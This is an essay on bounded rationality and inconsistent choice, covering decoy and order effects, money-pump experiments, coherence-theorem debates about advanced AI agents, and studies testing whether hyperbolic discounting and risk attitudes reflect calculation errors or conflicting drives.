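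That makes the theory easier to test, and the results for Huber, Payne and Puto's beers are some evidence against it. Suppose 20 quality points are worth 80 cents to a buyer, so that the two original beers are equally good. The competitor's ratio is then one-third with either a $1.80 decoy rated 30 or a $2.20 decoy rated 50. The target dominates both decoys, so under the theory they should have the same effect. But in that study, decoys like the $2.20 beer had a much smaller effect than decoys like the $1.80 one.

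The same ratio helps to explain why people overprice long shots. A 90 per cent chance of $10 and a 10 per cent chance of $90 are both worth $9 on average. When someone compares each bet with a sure $8, the ratio is 0.38 for the safer bet and 0.06 for the long shot. She can therefore price the safer bet fairly accurately but has little idea what to ask for the long shot. In Shubatt and Yang's account, people who struggle to compare a bet with money give prices that are too close to the middle of the range they are considering.

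If that range runs from zero to the prize, its middle is $5 for the safer bet and $45 for the long shot. A person who gives the middle a tenth of the weight for the safer bet and half for the long shot will price them at $8.60 and $27, but she may still choose the safer bet when she compares the two directly.

The explanation depends on what she assumes when a comparison is unclear. If she knew that bets in this experiment were usually worth about $9, her uncertainty would pull both prices toward $9 and the reversal would disappear. Difficult comparisons make errors more likely, but whether the errors tend to go in one direction depends on the agent's expectations. Like information that takes effort to acquire, difficult comparisons show only that a limited agent may be inconsistent.

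### Remembering too little of a list

Memory limits support a stronger conclusion. *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) models a chooser as a simple machine that reads a list of options one at a time. The machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state is its only record of the options it has read. After reading an option, it either stops and chooses or moves to a state and reads the next one. If it reaches the end of the list, it has to choose.

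Suppose there are four possible flights, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the traveller. To find the best flight on any list, the machine must store the best one so far. It needs three states, one each for a best so far of 1, 2 and 3. It doesn't need a fourth, because it can stop when it reaches the flight worth 4. With n possible options, choosing the best takes n − 1 states.

Salant proves that any machine with fewer than n − 1 states, where n is the number of options, makes some choices that depend on the order of the list. The proof considers what the machine does after reading its first option. If it would stop at either of two options, A or B, it picks whichever comes first. If it would move to the same state after either one, its choice can't depend on which one it read. It must choose B from a list that shows B twice, so it also chooses B from a list that shows A and then B. By the same reasoning,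 it chooses A from a list that shows B and then A, so it picks whichever comes last. To avoid both problems, the machine can stop at no more than one option and needs a separate state for each of the other n − 1.

The simplest machine has one state. It might take the first flight worth at least 3 and, if there is none, take the last flight on the list. It then chooses 3 if the list is 3 then 4, but 4 if the order is reversed. If the list is 2 then 1, it chooses 1, even though the better flight came first.

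This can still be the best rule for a machine with so little memory. Suppose each flight is equally likely to be any of the four, and the list has an even chance of ending after each one. The expected value of reading on is 2.83, so the machine should accept a 3 and pass over a 2. Choosing at random earns 2.50 on average and always finding the best flight earns 2.92. The one-state machine earns 2.83, which is almost four-fifths of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

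If the machine has more states, its best rule is to remember a few particular options and, after seeing one of them, raise the standard that later options must meet. It still tends to favour options near the start of the list, and it sometimes chooses an option in last place that it would have passed over earlier in the list.

A machine with too few states must be inconsistent, whatever its goal. But among rules that ignore the order of the options, always choosing the best option takes the fewest states. A chooser who picks the compromise option in every order needs more states than one who maximises, and so does the diner who switches from chicken to steak when frog's legs are on the menu. A shortage of states can therefore explain order effects, but it can't by itself explain a compromise effect that is the same in every order.

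This limit may matter more for people than for computers. A thousand possible flights require 999 states, which a computer can label with ten binary digits. *Procedural Decision-Making In The Face Of Complexity* (Arrieta and Nielsen, 2024) reports that Banovetz and Oprea found that people dislike using rules that require tracking many states.

Order effects outside the laboratory may have causes other than limited memory. Salant cites an internal American Airlines study from 1981 in which travel agents booked the first flight on their screens 53 per cent of the time. The agents could look back up the list instead of remembering it, so they may have booked the first flight to avoid reading further. Salant notes that counting states leaves out the effort of searching.

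### Too many combinations to check

Even an agent with perfect information and plenty of memory can run out of time. Thirty yes-or-no decisions can be combined in more than a billion ways, and each further decision doubles the number. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks what an agent can achieve if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, such as its square or cube. This limit, which computer scientists call polynomial time, rules out checking every combination.

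One way to save time is narrow bracketing, which means making each decision as if the others didn't exist. In one of Camara's examples, a person chooses between a ticket that wins her an apple if a coin lands heads and one that wins her an apple if it lands tails. She then makes the same choice for an orange, and the same coin toss decides both. She can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. If she picks heads for one fruit and tails for the other, she is certain to have something to eat. But if she considers each fruit separately, all the tickets look equally good, so she may pick heads both times and have a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing.

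Camara proves that an agent must bracket narrowly if its choices always maximise the expected value of some utility function, it treats its decisions as interchangeable (as an investor might treat income from different shares), and it works in polynomial time. Its utility function must then be a sum of separate terms, one for each decision. For example, an investor who cares only about her total income would have to be indifferent to risk. If the decisions aren't interchangeable, the agent can take a limited number of connections between them into account.

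The proof assumes P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions are easy to check. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists believed it. If an agent could quickly maximise a utility function of any other form, people could use its choices to solve problems that are thought to have no fast solution.

Under this theorem, an agent short of time can still be consistent. A risk-averse investor, for example, could choose consistently by acting as if she didn't mind risk, but she would then be pursuing an objective other than her own.

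An agent may serve its own objective better by making choices that break the axioms of expected utility. Suppose an agent has to make 98 decisions before someone draws one of 100 numbered balls. In each decision, it chooses between a ticket that pays $1 if one particular ball is drawn and a ticket that pays $1 if ball 99 or ball 100 is drawn. The particular ball is different for each decision. The agent wants to maximise the average square root of its total winnings.

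| Method | What the agent wins | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Makes each decision separately | $98 with a 2% chance | 0.20 |
| Always takes the single-ball ticket | $1 with a 98% chance | 0.98 |
| Considers the tickets it already holds | $1 with a 99% chance | 0.99 |

When each decision is considered separately, the two-ball ticket always looks better because it is twice as likely to pay. The agent in the last row also takes that ticket in its first decision. A second two-ball ticket would add only 0.41 to its score in 2 per cent of cases, while a single-ball ticket would add 1 to its score in 1 per cent of cases. The agent therefore takes the single-ball ticket from then on and reaches the best possible score.

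Computer scientists call this last method a greedy algorithm. Camara proves that for this objective, and many others with diminishing returns, the greedy algorithm always achieves at least half of the best possible score. Camara also proves, assuming a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time agent that obeys the expected-utility axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of that score as the number of decisions grows. With 10,000 balls and 9,998 decisions, the agent that makes each decision separately would score 0.02.

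Breaking these axioms isn't always incoherent. The greedy agent makes its first decision without considering later ones, as if the first were infinitely more important. This violates the continuity axiom, but an agent with such extreme priorities could still have a single stable ranking. Camara's stronger example is an agent that computes both the greedy choice and the choice of a fast agent that obeys the axioms, then takes whichever scores better. It never does worse than the agent that obeys the axioms, and it achieves at least half of the best possible score. But it is incoherent because it effectively uses different rankings for different sets of options.

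People often bracket narrowly. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classifies 68 to 78 per cent of participants in its experiments as narrow bracketers, and only 6 to 13 per cent as considering their decisions together. Camara's theorems don't directly explain why people bracket narrowly in small problems. Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions about gains and losses had only four combinations, which a polynomial-time agent could easily check. People may be using a habit that saves time in larger problems, or they may not realise that the decisions are connected.

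A common objection to this kind of theory is that it judges agents by the hardest problems they could face. Camara, in *Tractable Choice* (2023), considers a method that finds the best option within a minute for 99 per cent of problems but needs a year for the rest. A sensible agent would run it for a minute and settle for something worse if it hadn't finished. Camara replies that this agent isn't rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time, and that the definition of rationality should therefore change. The reply is fair, but it means we can't use the theorems to work out how often an agent short of time would make ordinary decisions inconsistently.

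## What inconsistent choice costs, and whether correction removes it

Someone who acts on both her choices and her prices when they conflict can lose money and get nothing in return. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed students how this could happen, and later experimenters took real money from participants in the same way. Most of those participants quickly became more consistent, but it is less clear that they learned what the bets were worth to them. Outside the laboratory, few people meet anyone who exploits them like this.

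### The money pump, trade by trade

A recording of one of the interviews survives. Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* dates it to May 1968. A student had considered two bets. Bet A offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, with a loss of 150 otherwise. Bet B offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, with a loss of 100 otherwise. He had chosen B over A three times, but he finally priced A at 550 points and B at 400. Lichtenstein talked him through three trades, and he agreed to each.

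| Trade | What he then holds | Points gained or lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Buys Bet A for 550 points | Bet A | −550 |
| Swaps Bet A for Bet B, which he prefers | Bet B | −550 |
| Sells Bet B for 401 points, one more than his price | No bet | −149 |

Lichtenstein could then start again with Bet A. Before making the last trade, the student remarked that he was losing money, and he accepted that his answers were inconsistent. But he disliked both ways of correcting them. He could lower his price for A to 399 points, but he wouldn't want to sell it for so little. He could choose A over B, but he would be happier playing B. He hadn't settled on either correction when the interview ended.

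The first trade is the weakest part of the pump, because the student had named the lowest price at which he would sell Bet A, and many people would not pay that much to buy it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students in their real-money experiment. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything. One student said he used one model for choosing and another for pricing, and that both were good enough for betting. Another said that a bet's worth to him changed when he had nothing to compare it with.

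Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that rough pricing methods may save effort and lead to nearly the same results as the best method, provided that nobody has set up the situation to exploit them. They did not call this behaviour irrational.

### What a reversal costs

In most experiments an inconsistent answer costs very little. The economist Glenn Harrison calculated in 1994 that participants in one earlier study had lost an average of 0.64 cents per decision. Each decision had a one in 18 chance of counting toward payment, so the average loss on a decision that did count was about 12 cents, for bets worth between $1.67 and $3.85 on average.

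Braga (2003) suspects in *Preference Reversal* that the true losses were larger. Suppose a long shot is worth $3 to a participant, but she prices it at $5, and the experimenter's random offer is equally likely to be any amount up to $10. Her mistake matters only if the offer falls between $3 and $5, which happens 20 per cent of the time. She then misses a sale that would have gained her $1 on average, so her expected loss is 20 cents. Harrison couldn't observe the $3 value. If she chose the safer bet and priced it at $4, he could infer only that the long shot was worth less than $4 to her, so he would calculate a loss of 5 cents.

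Harrison also made the safer bets more valuable than the long shots. Reversals of both kinds fell from 45 per cent of choices to 15 per cent when the difference in expected value was 50 cents, and to 10 per cent when it was $1. Larger stakes may have made people more careful, but small pricing errors are also less likely to change the order of two bets when one is clearly better.

### When experimenters took the money

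In 1985, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien tested what happens when an experimenter actually exploits preference reversals. Participants chose between the bets in six pairs and priced each bet, then repeated both tasks. After each round, the experimenter ran the money pump on one group, once for every reversal. Participants knew that the experimenter could make any trade their answers allowed, but nobody had warned them about the pump.

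| Group | Reversals per person, first round | Reversals per person, second round | Average price gap in a reversal, first round | Average price gap in a reversal, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Money pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Losing money made reversals less frequent, but practice alone barely reduced them. The gap between the two prices shrank in both groups, so people learned something even when nobody exploited them.

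In 1990, Chu and Chu repeated the money pump on each pair of bets until the participant's answers were consistent. Of 83 people, 29 reversed on the first pair, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds. Of these 29, five reversed on the second pair and none on the third. Across all 83 people, reversals fell from 35 per cent on the first pair to 19 per cent on the second and 8 per cent on the third.

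However, Chu and Chu's participants never played the bets. They could avoid every loss by giving the higher price to whichever bet they had chosen, so their answers didn't have to reflect what they liked. As Braga points out, shoppers who buy things for their own use rarely face such an obvious penalty for inconsistency.

Later experiments suggest that people learn more from a money pump than how to avoid it. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes work by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren in which people who had lost money to a pump also became more consistent about imaginary gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, even though nobody could exploit those answers. The main change was lower prices for long shots. In a follow-up, hypothetical examples of money pumps had similar effects.

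Lower prices for long shots may be real progress, because they should bring people's prices closer to their choices. But people could get the same improvement by following a simple rule, such as never asking much for a long shot, without knowing what any particular bet was worth to them.

### Markets without a money pump

Ordinary markets might correct people more gently. Cox and Grether tested this in 1996 with auctions repeated five times for each bet. Five people each named a selling price, and the lowest bidder sold her bet at the second-lowest price. Among people who chose the safer bet, the share who priced the long shot higher fell from 75 per cent in the first auction to 28 per cent in the fifth. Among those who chose the long shot, the share who priced the safer bet higher rose from 8 to 33 per cent. The two rates ended up close, so the remaining inconsistencies looked more like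 random error.

But participants' prices also tended to follow earlier market prices. The second-lowest of five prices is usually below the middle one, especially for long shots, because people disagree widely about what those are worth. Copying the market would therefore have lowered participants' prices for long shots even if they had learned nothing about their own preferences.

Loomes and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the market price at the middle of the group's prices. Over six rounds, 175 students traded two bets, a 19 per cent chance of £18 and an 81 per cent chance of £4, and then chose between them.

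| Prices used | Usual reversals, first round | Usual reversals, sixth round | Opposite reversals, first round | Opposite reversals, sixth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices | 49 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| Buying prices | 39 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

Reversals persisted, but the same trading reduced another inconsistency, the gap between the average selling and buying prices of the long shot, from £1.46 to 53 pence. Loomes and colleagues suggest that people learned not to haggle in an auction where haggling didn't help, but kept working out prices the same way. A seller who asks too much may miss a good sale, but she will recognise the mistake only if she already has some idea of what the bet is worth to her.

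Knowing more about the options may reduce preference reversals more than losing money to a money pump (a series of trades that exploits inconsistent preferences), although neither of the following studies used one. In a 1994 study by Peter Bohm, 32 finance students chose between real payments of 1,000 kronor in three months and 1,200 kronor in fifteen, and also bid for each. Only 15 per cent of those who chose the earlier payment bid more for the later one, and 18 per cent of the others made the opposite reversal. *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal* (Kim and Hoffman, 2015) reports that reversals disappear when people watch the bets being played before they decide.

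### The pressure towards coherence

Some writers on advanced AI argue that a capable agent will become coherent because incoherence is wasteful. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His first example is a money pump in which an agent with circular preferences between pizza toppings pays a penny and ends up with the slice it started with. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in some way it cares about and worse in none.

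Yudkowsky's hospital example shows that an agent can lose in this way even when no one is exploiting it. An administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. He could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that would save one life, or $10,000 on training nurses, which would save about 100 lives. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the training, he saves about 99 fewer lives and spends $990,000 more than if he had done the reverse. To avoid this, he must spend roughly as if he put a consistent price on a life.

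This is a good reason to expect pressure towards coherence when an agent makes many connected decisions with one budget, but a weaker reason to expect full coherence. According to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a money-pump argument has to show that a person would lose in "some possible situation", but she may never be in that situation. Loomes and colleagues note that outside the laboratory obvious money pumps are mostly confidence tricks, and that people protect themselves with simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers. A person with such a habit can keep her money without having consistent preferences.

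Checking for consistency can also take more effort than it is worth. Suppose a person prices 200 things a year and would need five minutes to check each price against her other choices, or nearly 17 hours in total. If skipping the checks means losing $20 to a trickster once before she catches on, she may sensibly skip them. Yudkowsky himself says that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. He adds that a powerful AI's remaining inconsistencies might be too subtle for people to notice, so they could still treat it as coherent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites an argument by Adam Bales that acting as an expected-utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits.

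### What the coherence theorems prove

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* suggests it may be possible to prove that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ranking must be following a dominated strategy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the usually cited theorems proves that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid such strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility theory exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but their theorem does not concern dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

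Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley gives the example of a person who violates completeness because she can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But she can't rank those two either, so she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

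A trader might try to exploit this gap. She starts with the egg and a dollar, and he offers her the album in exchange. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she may accept again, which leaves her a dollar poorer. But she doesn't have to accept either trade. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the egg with the dollar when she took the album, so she refuses the egg alone. If her definite preferences are transitive, and she knows what trades are coming and can plan for them, this rule protects her without ever making her act against a preference.

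Critics of Thornley's argument objected that he defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, because the theorems he listed connect reasonable-looking principles with expected utility. The theorems do make that connection, but they don't prove that agents without complete preferences must lose. Another objection is that an agent that follows the rule for long enough may look as if its preferences were complete. For example, once the woman has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, she will refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. But she could equally have kept the egg at the start, and an agent with many such gaps in its preferences could behave very differently from one that maximises expected utility.

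johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, offered a theorem for a setting where every action has a certain result and the agent's values concern only how things stand at a final time. A theorem like this can show that coherence follows from particular assumptions, but a setting without chance doesn't cover choices between gambles.

Thornley is right about the cited theorems, but his rule doesn't protect the student from 1968 from the pump. Taken at face value, the student's answers mean that he prefers paying 549 points for Bet A to having no bet, prefers B to A, and prefers having no bet to paying 549 points for B. These preferences are circular, so he can't avoid the pump without acting against at least one of them.

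*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that preferential gaps can still make a fully rational person appear to have limited rationality, if she has to state a preference between options she can't compare. If she picks the egg one day and the album the next, she may have made no mistake.

### Incoherent choices from a coherent procedure

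"Incoherent" can describe an agent's choices or the procedure that produces them. The definition of bounded optimality allows a procedure to be the best available for a single objective even though its choices fit no fixed ranking of the options.

Suppose a shopper wants the phone with the highest total score for battery, camera and memory. Each score is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, whatever the other scores are. When she compares two phones, she has time to check only one of the three scores for both phones, and she remembers nothing from earlier comparisons.

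| Phone | Battery | Camera | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |

Her best available procedure is to choose the phone that scores higher on the line she reads. Over many pairs of phones, this gives her an average total of 18.15, compared with 16.5 if she chose at random. But if the top line shows the battery for A and B, the camera for B and C, and the memory for C and A, she will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. No ranking of the phones fits those choices, although her objective never changed.

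A dealer who decides what goes on the top line can exploit her. Suppose each point is worth $1 to her and she owns phone B. The dealer charges her $1 to swap B for A, $1 to swap A for C and $1 to swap C for B. She expects to gain from every swap, but ends up with the same phone and $3 less. Her procedure was the best one for shops that, unlike this dealer, don't choose the top line to deceive her.

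The dealer profits from the trades she accepts whatever her reasons, so he needs only her choices to be incoherent. Yudkowsky's argument from dominated strategies also concerns an agent's choices. Inferring conflicting goals from her behaviour requires the stronger claim that her procedure doesn't serve any single objective well given her limits, which her circular choices don't establish. Those who think her inconsistency is efficient must show that she had no better procedure within those limits, not just that she had one goal.

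Losing money to the dealer would give her a reason to change her procedure, but she might not need to rank the phones. She could keep a note of what she has paid and refuse to buy back a phone she has just given up. That would stop this money pump, but she would still make the same circular choices in ordinary shops.

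## Evidence that separates limited computation from conflicting drives

Researchers can test whether inconsistent choices come from limited computation or conflicting drives by changing either people's motives or the calculation they have to do, while holding the other constant. The two explanations predict different results.

| What changes | If drives conflict | If computation is limited |
|---|---|---|
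| Hunger or temptation increases | Choices shift toward whatever satisfies the stronger drive | Little changes, unless people also think less carefully |
| The options become harder to evaluate | Little changes | Choices become more inconsistent |
| Only one goal is at stake | Inconsistency disappears | Inconsistency remains |

The clearest test gives people a single goal, because changing a drive such as hunger can affect how well they think as well as what they want. Such tests favour limited computation as the explanation for judgements of size and for much of the way people value delayed money. The case for conflicting drives is stronger when people face food and other immediate temptations.

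### Temptation and self-control

The psychologist George Ainslie argued in 1975 that people are impulsive because the value of a reward falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. Suppose a reward of A dollars in D days is worth A/(1 + D) to someone now. If she can have $50 today or $100 in three days, the values are 50 and 25, so she takes the $50. If both payments were ten days further away, the values would be 4.5 and 7.1, so she would plan to wait for the $100 but switch to the $50 once the ten days had passed.

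This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting. Under exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. An extra ten days then reduces both values in the same proportion, so she never changes her mind.

Someone who expects to give in to temptation may act beforehand to avoid doing so. In 1974 Ainslie gave ten pigeons a small amount of food immediately if they pecked a key, or a larger amount later if they didn't. Most of them pecked, and so got the smaller amount, on more than 95 per cent of trials. He then added a second key that they could peck earlier to prevent the small reward from being offered. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked it.

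Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin (1981) described a person as a planner, who cares about her whole life, and a series of doers, who each care only about the present. The planner may restrict the doers' choices, for instance by joining a Christmas savings club that pays little interest but makes the money hard to withdraw. Someone whose plans never conflicted with her later wishes would have no reason to join.

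People may also accept such restrictions by mistake. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members some contracts that penalised them for exercising too little and others that penalised them for exercising too much. About half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. Uncertainty about what the contracts were worth can explain both decisions more easily than a struggle with laziness can.

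A hungry person values food more, so even someone with a single goal should choose differently before and after lunch. But Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later, at a time of day when they would be either hungry or full. People who were hungry when they chose picked more unhealthy snacks, although their current hunger would have passed by then. When the snacks arrived, people could change their minds, and many switched from a healthy snack to an unhealthy one.

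We would expect this switch if a wish to eat well competes with an appetite for whatever food is available. The effect of current hunger on the choice of next week's snack is harder to classify. Hunger may have influenced a choice that could not relieve it, or people may have used their current hunger as a rough estimate of how hungry they would be next week.

### One valuation system or two

McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004) looked for brain areas that correspond to the planner and the doer. They scanned 14 people as they chose between smaller gift certificates sooner and larger ones later. Areas associated with reward, including the ventral striatum and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the certificates was available that day. Areas associated with deliberate reasoning, in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, were active regardless of the delays.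 When people chose to wait despite being offered a certificate that day, the reasoning areas were relatively more active than the reward areas.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) offered a simpler interpretation. They gave people choices between $20 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of up to six months, and used the choices to estimate how much each person valued the delayed sums. If the reward areas belonged to an impatient system, their activity should have fallen faster with delay than those values did. Instead, it fell at about the same rate in both patient and impatient people. The reward areas may therefore respond to how much a person values an option, and more strongly to immediate rewards because people value them more.

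Figner, Knoch and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards over larger delayed ones more often, but they judged the rewards to be as attractive as before, and their choices between two delayed rewards didn't change. This is better evidence for conflicting drives than the scans are, because disrupting one area changed what people chose without changing what they said they valued. It suggests that resisting an immediate reward takes a separate step, which can fail. The result can be explained without two complete valuation systems, each with its own ranking.

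### Discounting without a delay

If temptation causes hyperbolic discounting, people should stop discounting this way when they don't have to wait for anything. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delay and keeping the arithmetic. In one task, participants said how much money now would be as good as, for example, $50 in 12 months. In the other, they valued an immediate payment of $50 after it had been reduced by 4 per cent 12 times in a row. This payment is worth $50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64, to anyone who prefers more money to less.

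Participants valued the shrinking sums as if discounting hyperbolically. They undervalued sums that shrank only a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times. (After 84 steps, $50 is worth only $1.62.) Enke and colleagues converted each answer to an annual discount rate, which should be the same for any number of steps. The rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of real delay and by 4.8 points, 86 per cent as much, for every 12 steps of shrinking.

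All 500 participants did both tasks, and those who gave high values in one tended to give high values in the other. The correlation was 0.34 after allowing for differences between the questions. Other researchers have found a correlation about this high when the same people answer the same questions about delayed money several months apart.

Participants might have mixed up the two tasks and treated "12 times" as "12 months". To avoid this, Enke and colleagues based their main comparison on whichever task each person did first. The people who started with shrinking sums didn't yet know they would be asked about delays.

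One further test measured how hard people found the problem, and another varied it. In the first, 645 people valued delayed payments and said how sure they were of each answer. When they had no doubts and gave the same answer twice, their discount rate fell only a tenth as much with longer delays as it did in their other answers. In the second, Enke and colleagues made the arithmetic harder, for instance by writing $40 as (4 × 8/2) + (8 × 9/2) − 12 and allowing 25 seconds. Discounting became more hyperbolic, although the rewards and delays hadn't changed.

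But one effect did depend on waiting. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four to six months further into the future, people became slightly more patient, and their annual discount rate fell by about 4 percentage points. A special attraction to immediate money would produce this result. When the sums shrank instead of being delayed, the equivalent change raised the rate by about 4 points. The effect was no larger among people who doubted their answers than among people who were sure, so it probably isn't a calculation error.

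Miscalculation therefore seems to account for most of the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money, and temptation could explain the small remainder. That remainder might be larger for other rewards. The delayed sums were imaginary, and although the effect was about as large with real food-delivery vouchers, a voucher is less tempting than a meal in front of you.

### Gambles without risk

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) had used the same method to study gambles. Participants saw 100 boxes. For example, 90 might contain $25 each and the other 10 nothing. In the risky version, participants would receive the contents of one box picked at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 in this example.

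People usually overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones. With losses, they accept too little risk when a loss is unlikely and too much when it is likely. Prospect theory attributes this fourfold pattern to the weights people give to probabilities. In Oprea's main sample of 184 people, the pattern was about 97 per cent as strong in choices without risk as in choices with it.

Loss aversion also appeared in the riskless version, about 80 per cent as strong as with real gambles. Half the boxes contained a loss of $10, and participants said how much the other half would have to contain before they would accept the set. Someone who insists on at least $18 may have a good reason when she could lose $10, but in the riskless version she is turning down sets that would certainly pay her up to $4.

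Without risk, 82 per cent of participants showed the usual patterns, and 14 per cent showed them only when there was risk. People whose values were further from the correct ones in the riskless tasks tended to show stronger patterns with gambles (correlation 0.62). When Oprea asked for prices instead of choices from a list, the values changed about four times as much as when he removed the risk.

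### Did participants understand the boxes?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed these data in 2025 and concluded that the experiment had confused people. Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada that 75 per cent of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25 per cent, the median participant valued the riskless boxes correctly and the gambles roughly as prospect theory predicts.

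Confusion also showed in the answers. About 21 per cent of participants valued a smaller chance of winning $25 above a larger one, or made a similar error, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments. Some participants may have mistaken the riskless boxes for gambles. Others may have answered almost at random, which can look like the fourfold pattern. If someone picks numbers at random from $0 to $25, her answers will average $12.50, which is more than the expected value of a 10 per cent chance of $25 and less than that of a 90 per cent chance. People who answer both versions this way will also create a correlation between the two versions.

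Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that he had included the questions to train participants rather than test them. Participants had to correct each mistake before continuing, and their error rate on the riskless questions fell by more than half from the first question to the last. Only 12 per cent of all errors both occurred on the last question and suggested confusion between the two payment rules.

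Oprea also showed that the result depends on using medians. Among participants who made no mistakes in training, the mean values they gave the riskless boxes still differed from the correct ones in the direction of prospect theory, and the correlation between the two versions remained about as strong. Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, replied that the mean represents hardly anyone, since only 3 per cent of these participants gave a value close to the mean in the riskless version of the 10 per cent chance.

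Both statistics can be accurate. Suppose that 70 people in a hundred correctly value the riskless version of a 10 per cent chance of $25 at $2.50, and the other 30 pick a number at random between $0 and $25. The median is $2.50, but the mean is about $5.50. For a 90 per cent chance, the median is $22.50 and the mean about $19.50. So most of the careful participants may have made no mistake, while the mistakes of the rest moved the mean in the predicted direction. Oprea notes that about three-quarters of the errors went in that direction, but random answers would produce much the same pattern, since nine in ten of them would be too high for the 10 per cent chance.

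Simple choices between two options avoid this problem, because random answers only push the results toward an even split. Wu used such choices and found that people were more willing to gamble on small chances than on large ones, but treated the riskless versions alike. Oprea cites an earlier experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices with and without risk were nearly identical, so this evidence is mixed too.

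In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) raises a different objection. He accepts that the patterns can appear without risk, but argues that this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory partly on how people perceive brightness and temperature, and wrote in 1979 that its departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They never presented the patterns as a sensible taste for risk. Oprea says in a reply to Data Colada that his paper doesn't reject prospect theory, which has always been a description of what people do.

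### The 2026 experiments

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran experiments with more than 4,000 people to find out why risky and riskless choices look alike. They studied the preference for a sure amount over a small gamble of similar value, and the common ratio effect, in which that preference weakens when both options become less likely to pay.

Participants in one experiment filled in a table of each option's possible payoffs before they chose, which let Bernheim and colleagues identify people who had mistaken a riskless task for a gamble. Someone who always picked the larger amount in the riskless tasks would choose the "safe" option half the time and show no common ratio effect.

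| Task | Chose the safe option over the gamble | Common ratio effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 74% | 15 |
| Riskless, mistaken for risky | 71% | 23 |
| Riskless, not mistaken for risky | 53% | 4 |

The patterns nearly vanished among people who knew there was no risk. Bernheim and colleagues then gave 1,200 people a version closer to Oprea's. With prominent reminders that the riskless task involved no risk, people chose the "safe" option 53 per cent of the time and showed a common ratio effect of only 2 points. They still chose the smaller amount in 27 per cent of cases, so the task remained hard, but their errors no longer resembled caution.

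In an experiment with similar reminders, 82 per cent of participants said they had done calculations in the riskless tasks, compared with 48 per cent in the risky ones. If people use different methods for the two tasks, mistakes in one are weak evidence about the causes of behaviour in the other.

These results seriously weaken the argument that ordinary attitudes to risk are mostly calculation errors, but they offer little evidence of conflicting drives. A person with one goal can dislike risk, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a cautious motive and a bold one were competing. The delay-free experiments are more relevant to that question, because economists have explained hyperbolic discounting by temptation and by conflict between present and future selves.

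Bernheim and colleagues also questioned Enke and colleagues' assumption that self-reported doubt is a sign of error. People who were less than fully confident about a risky choice most often explained that they couldn't know what they would receive. They may have been sure that the gamble was right for them and doubted only whether it would pay.

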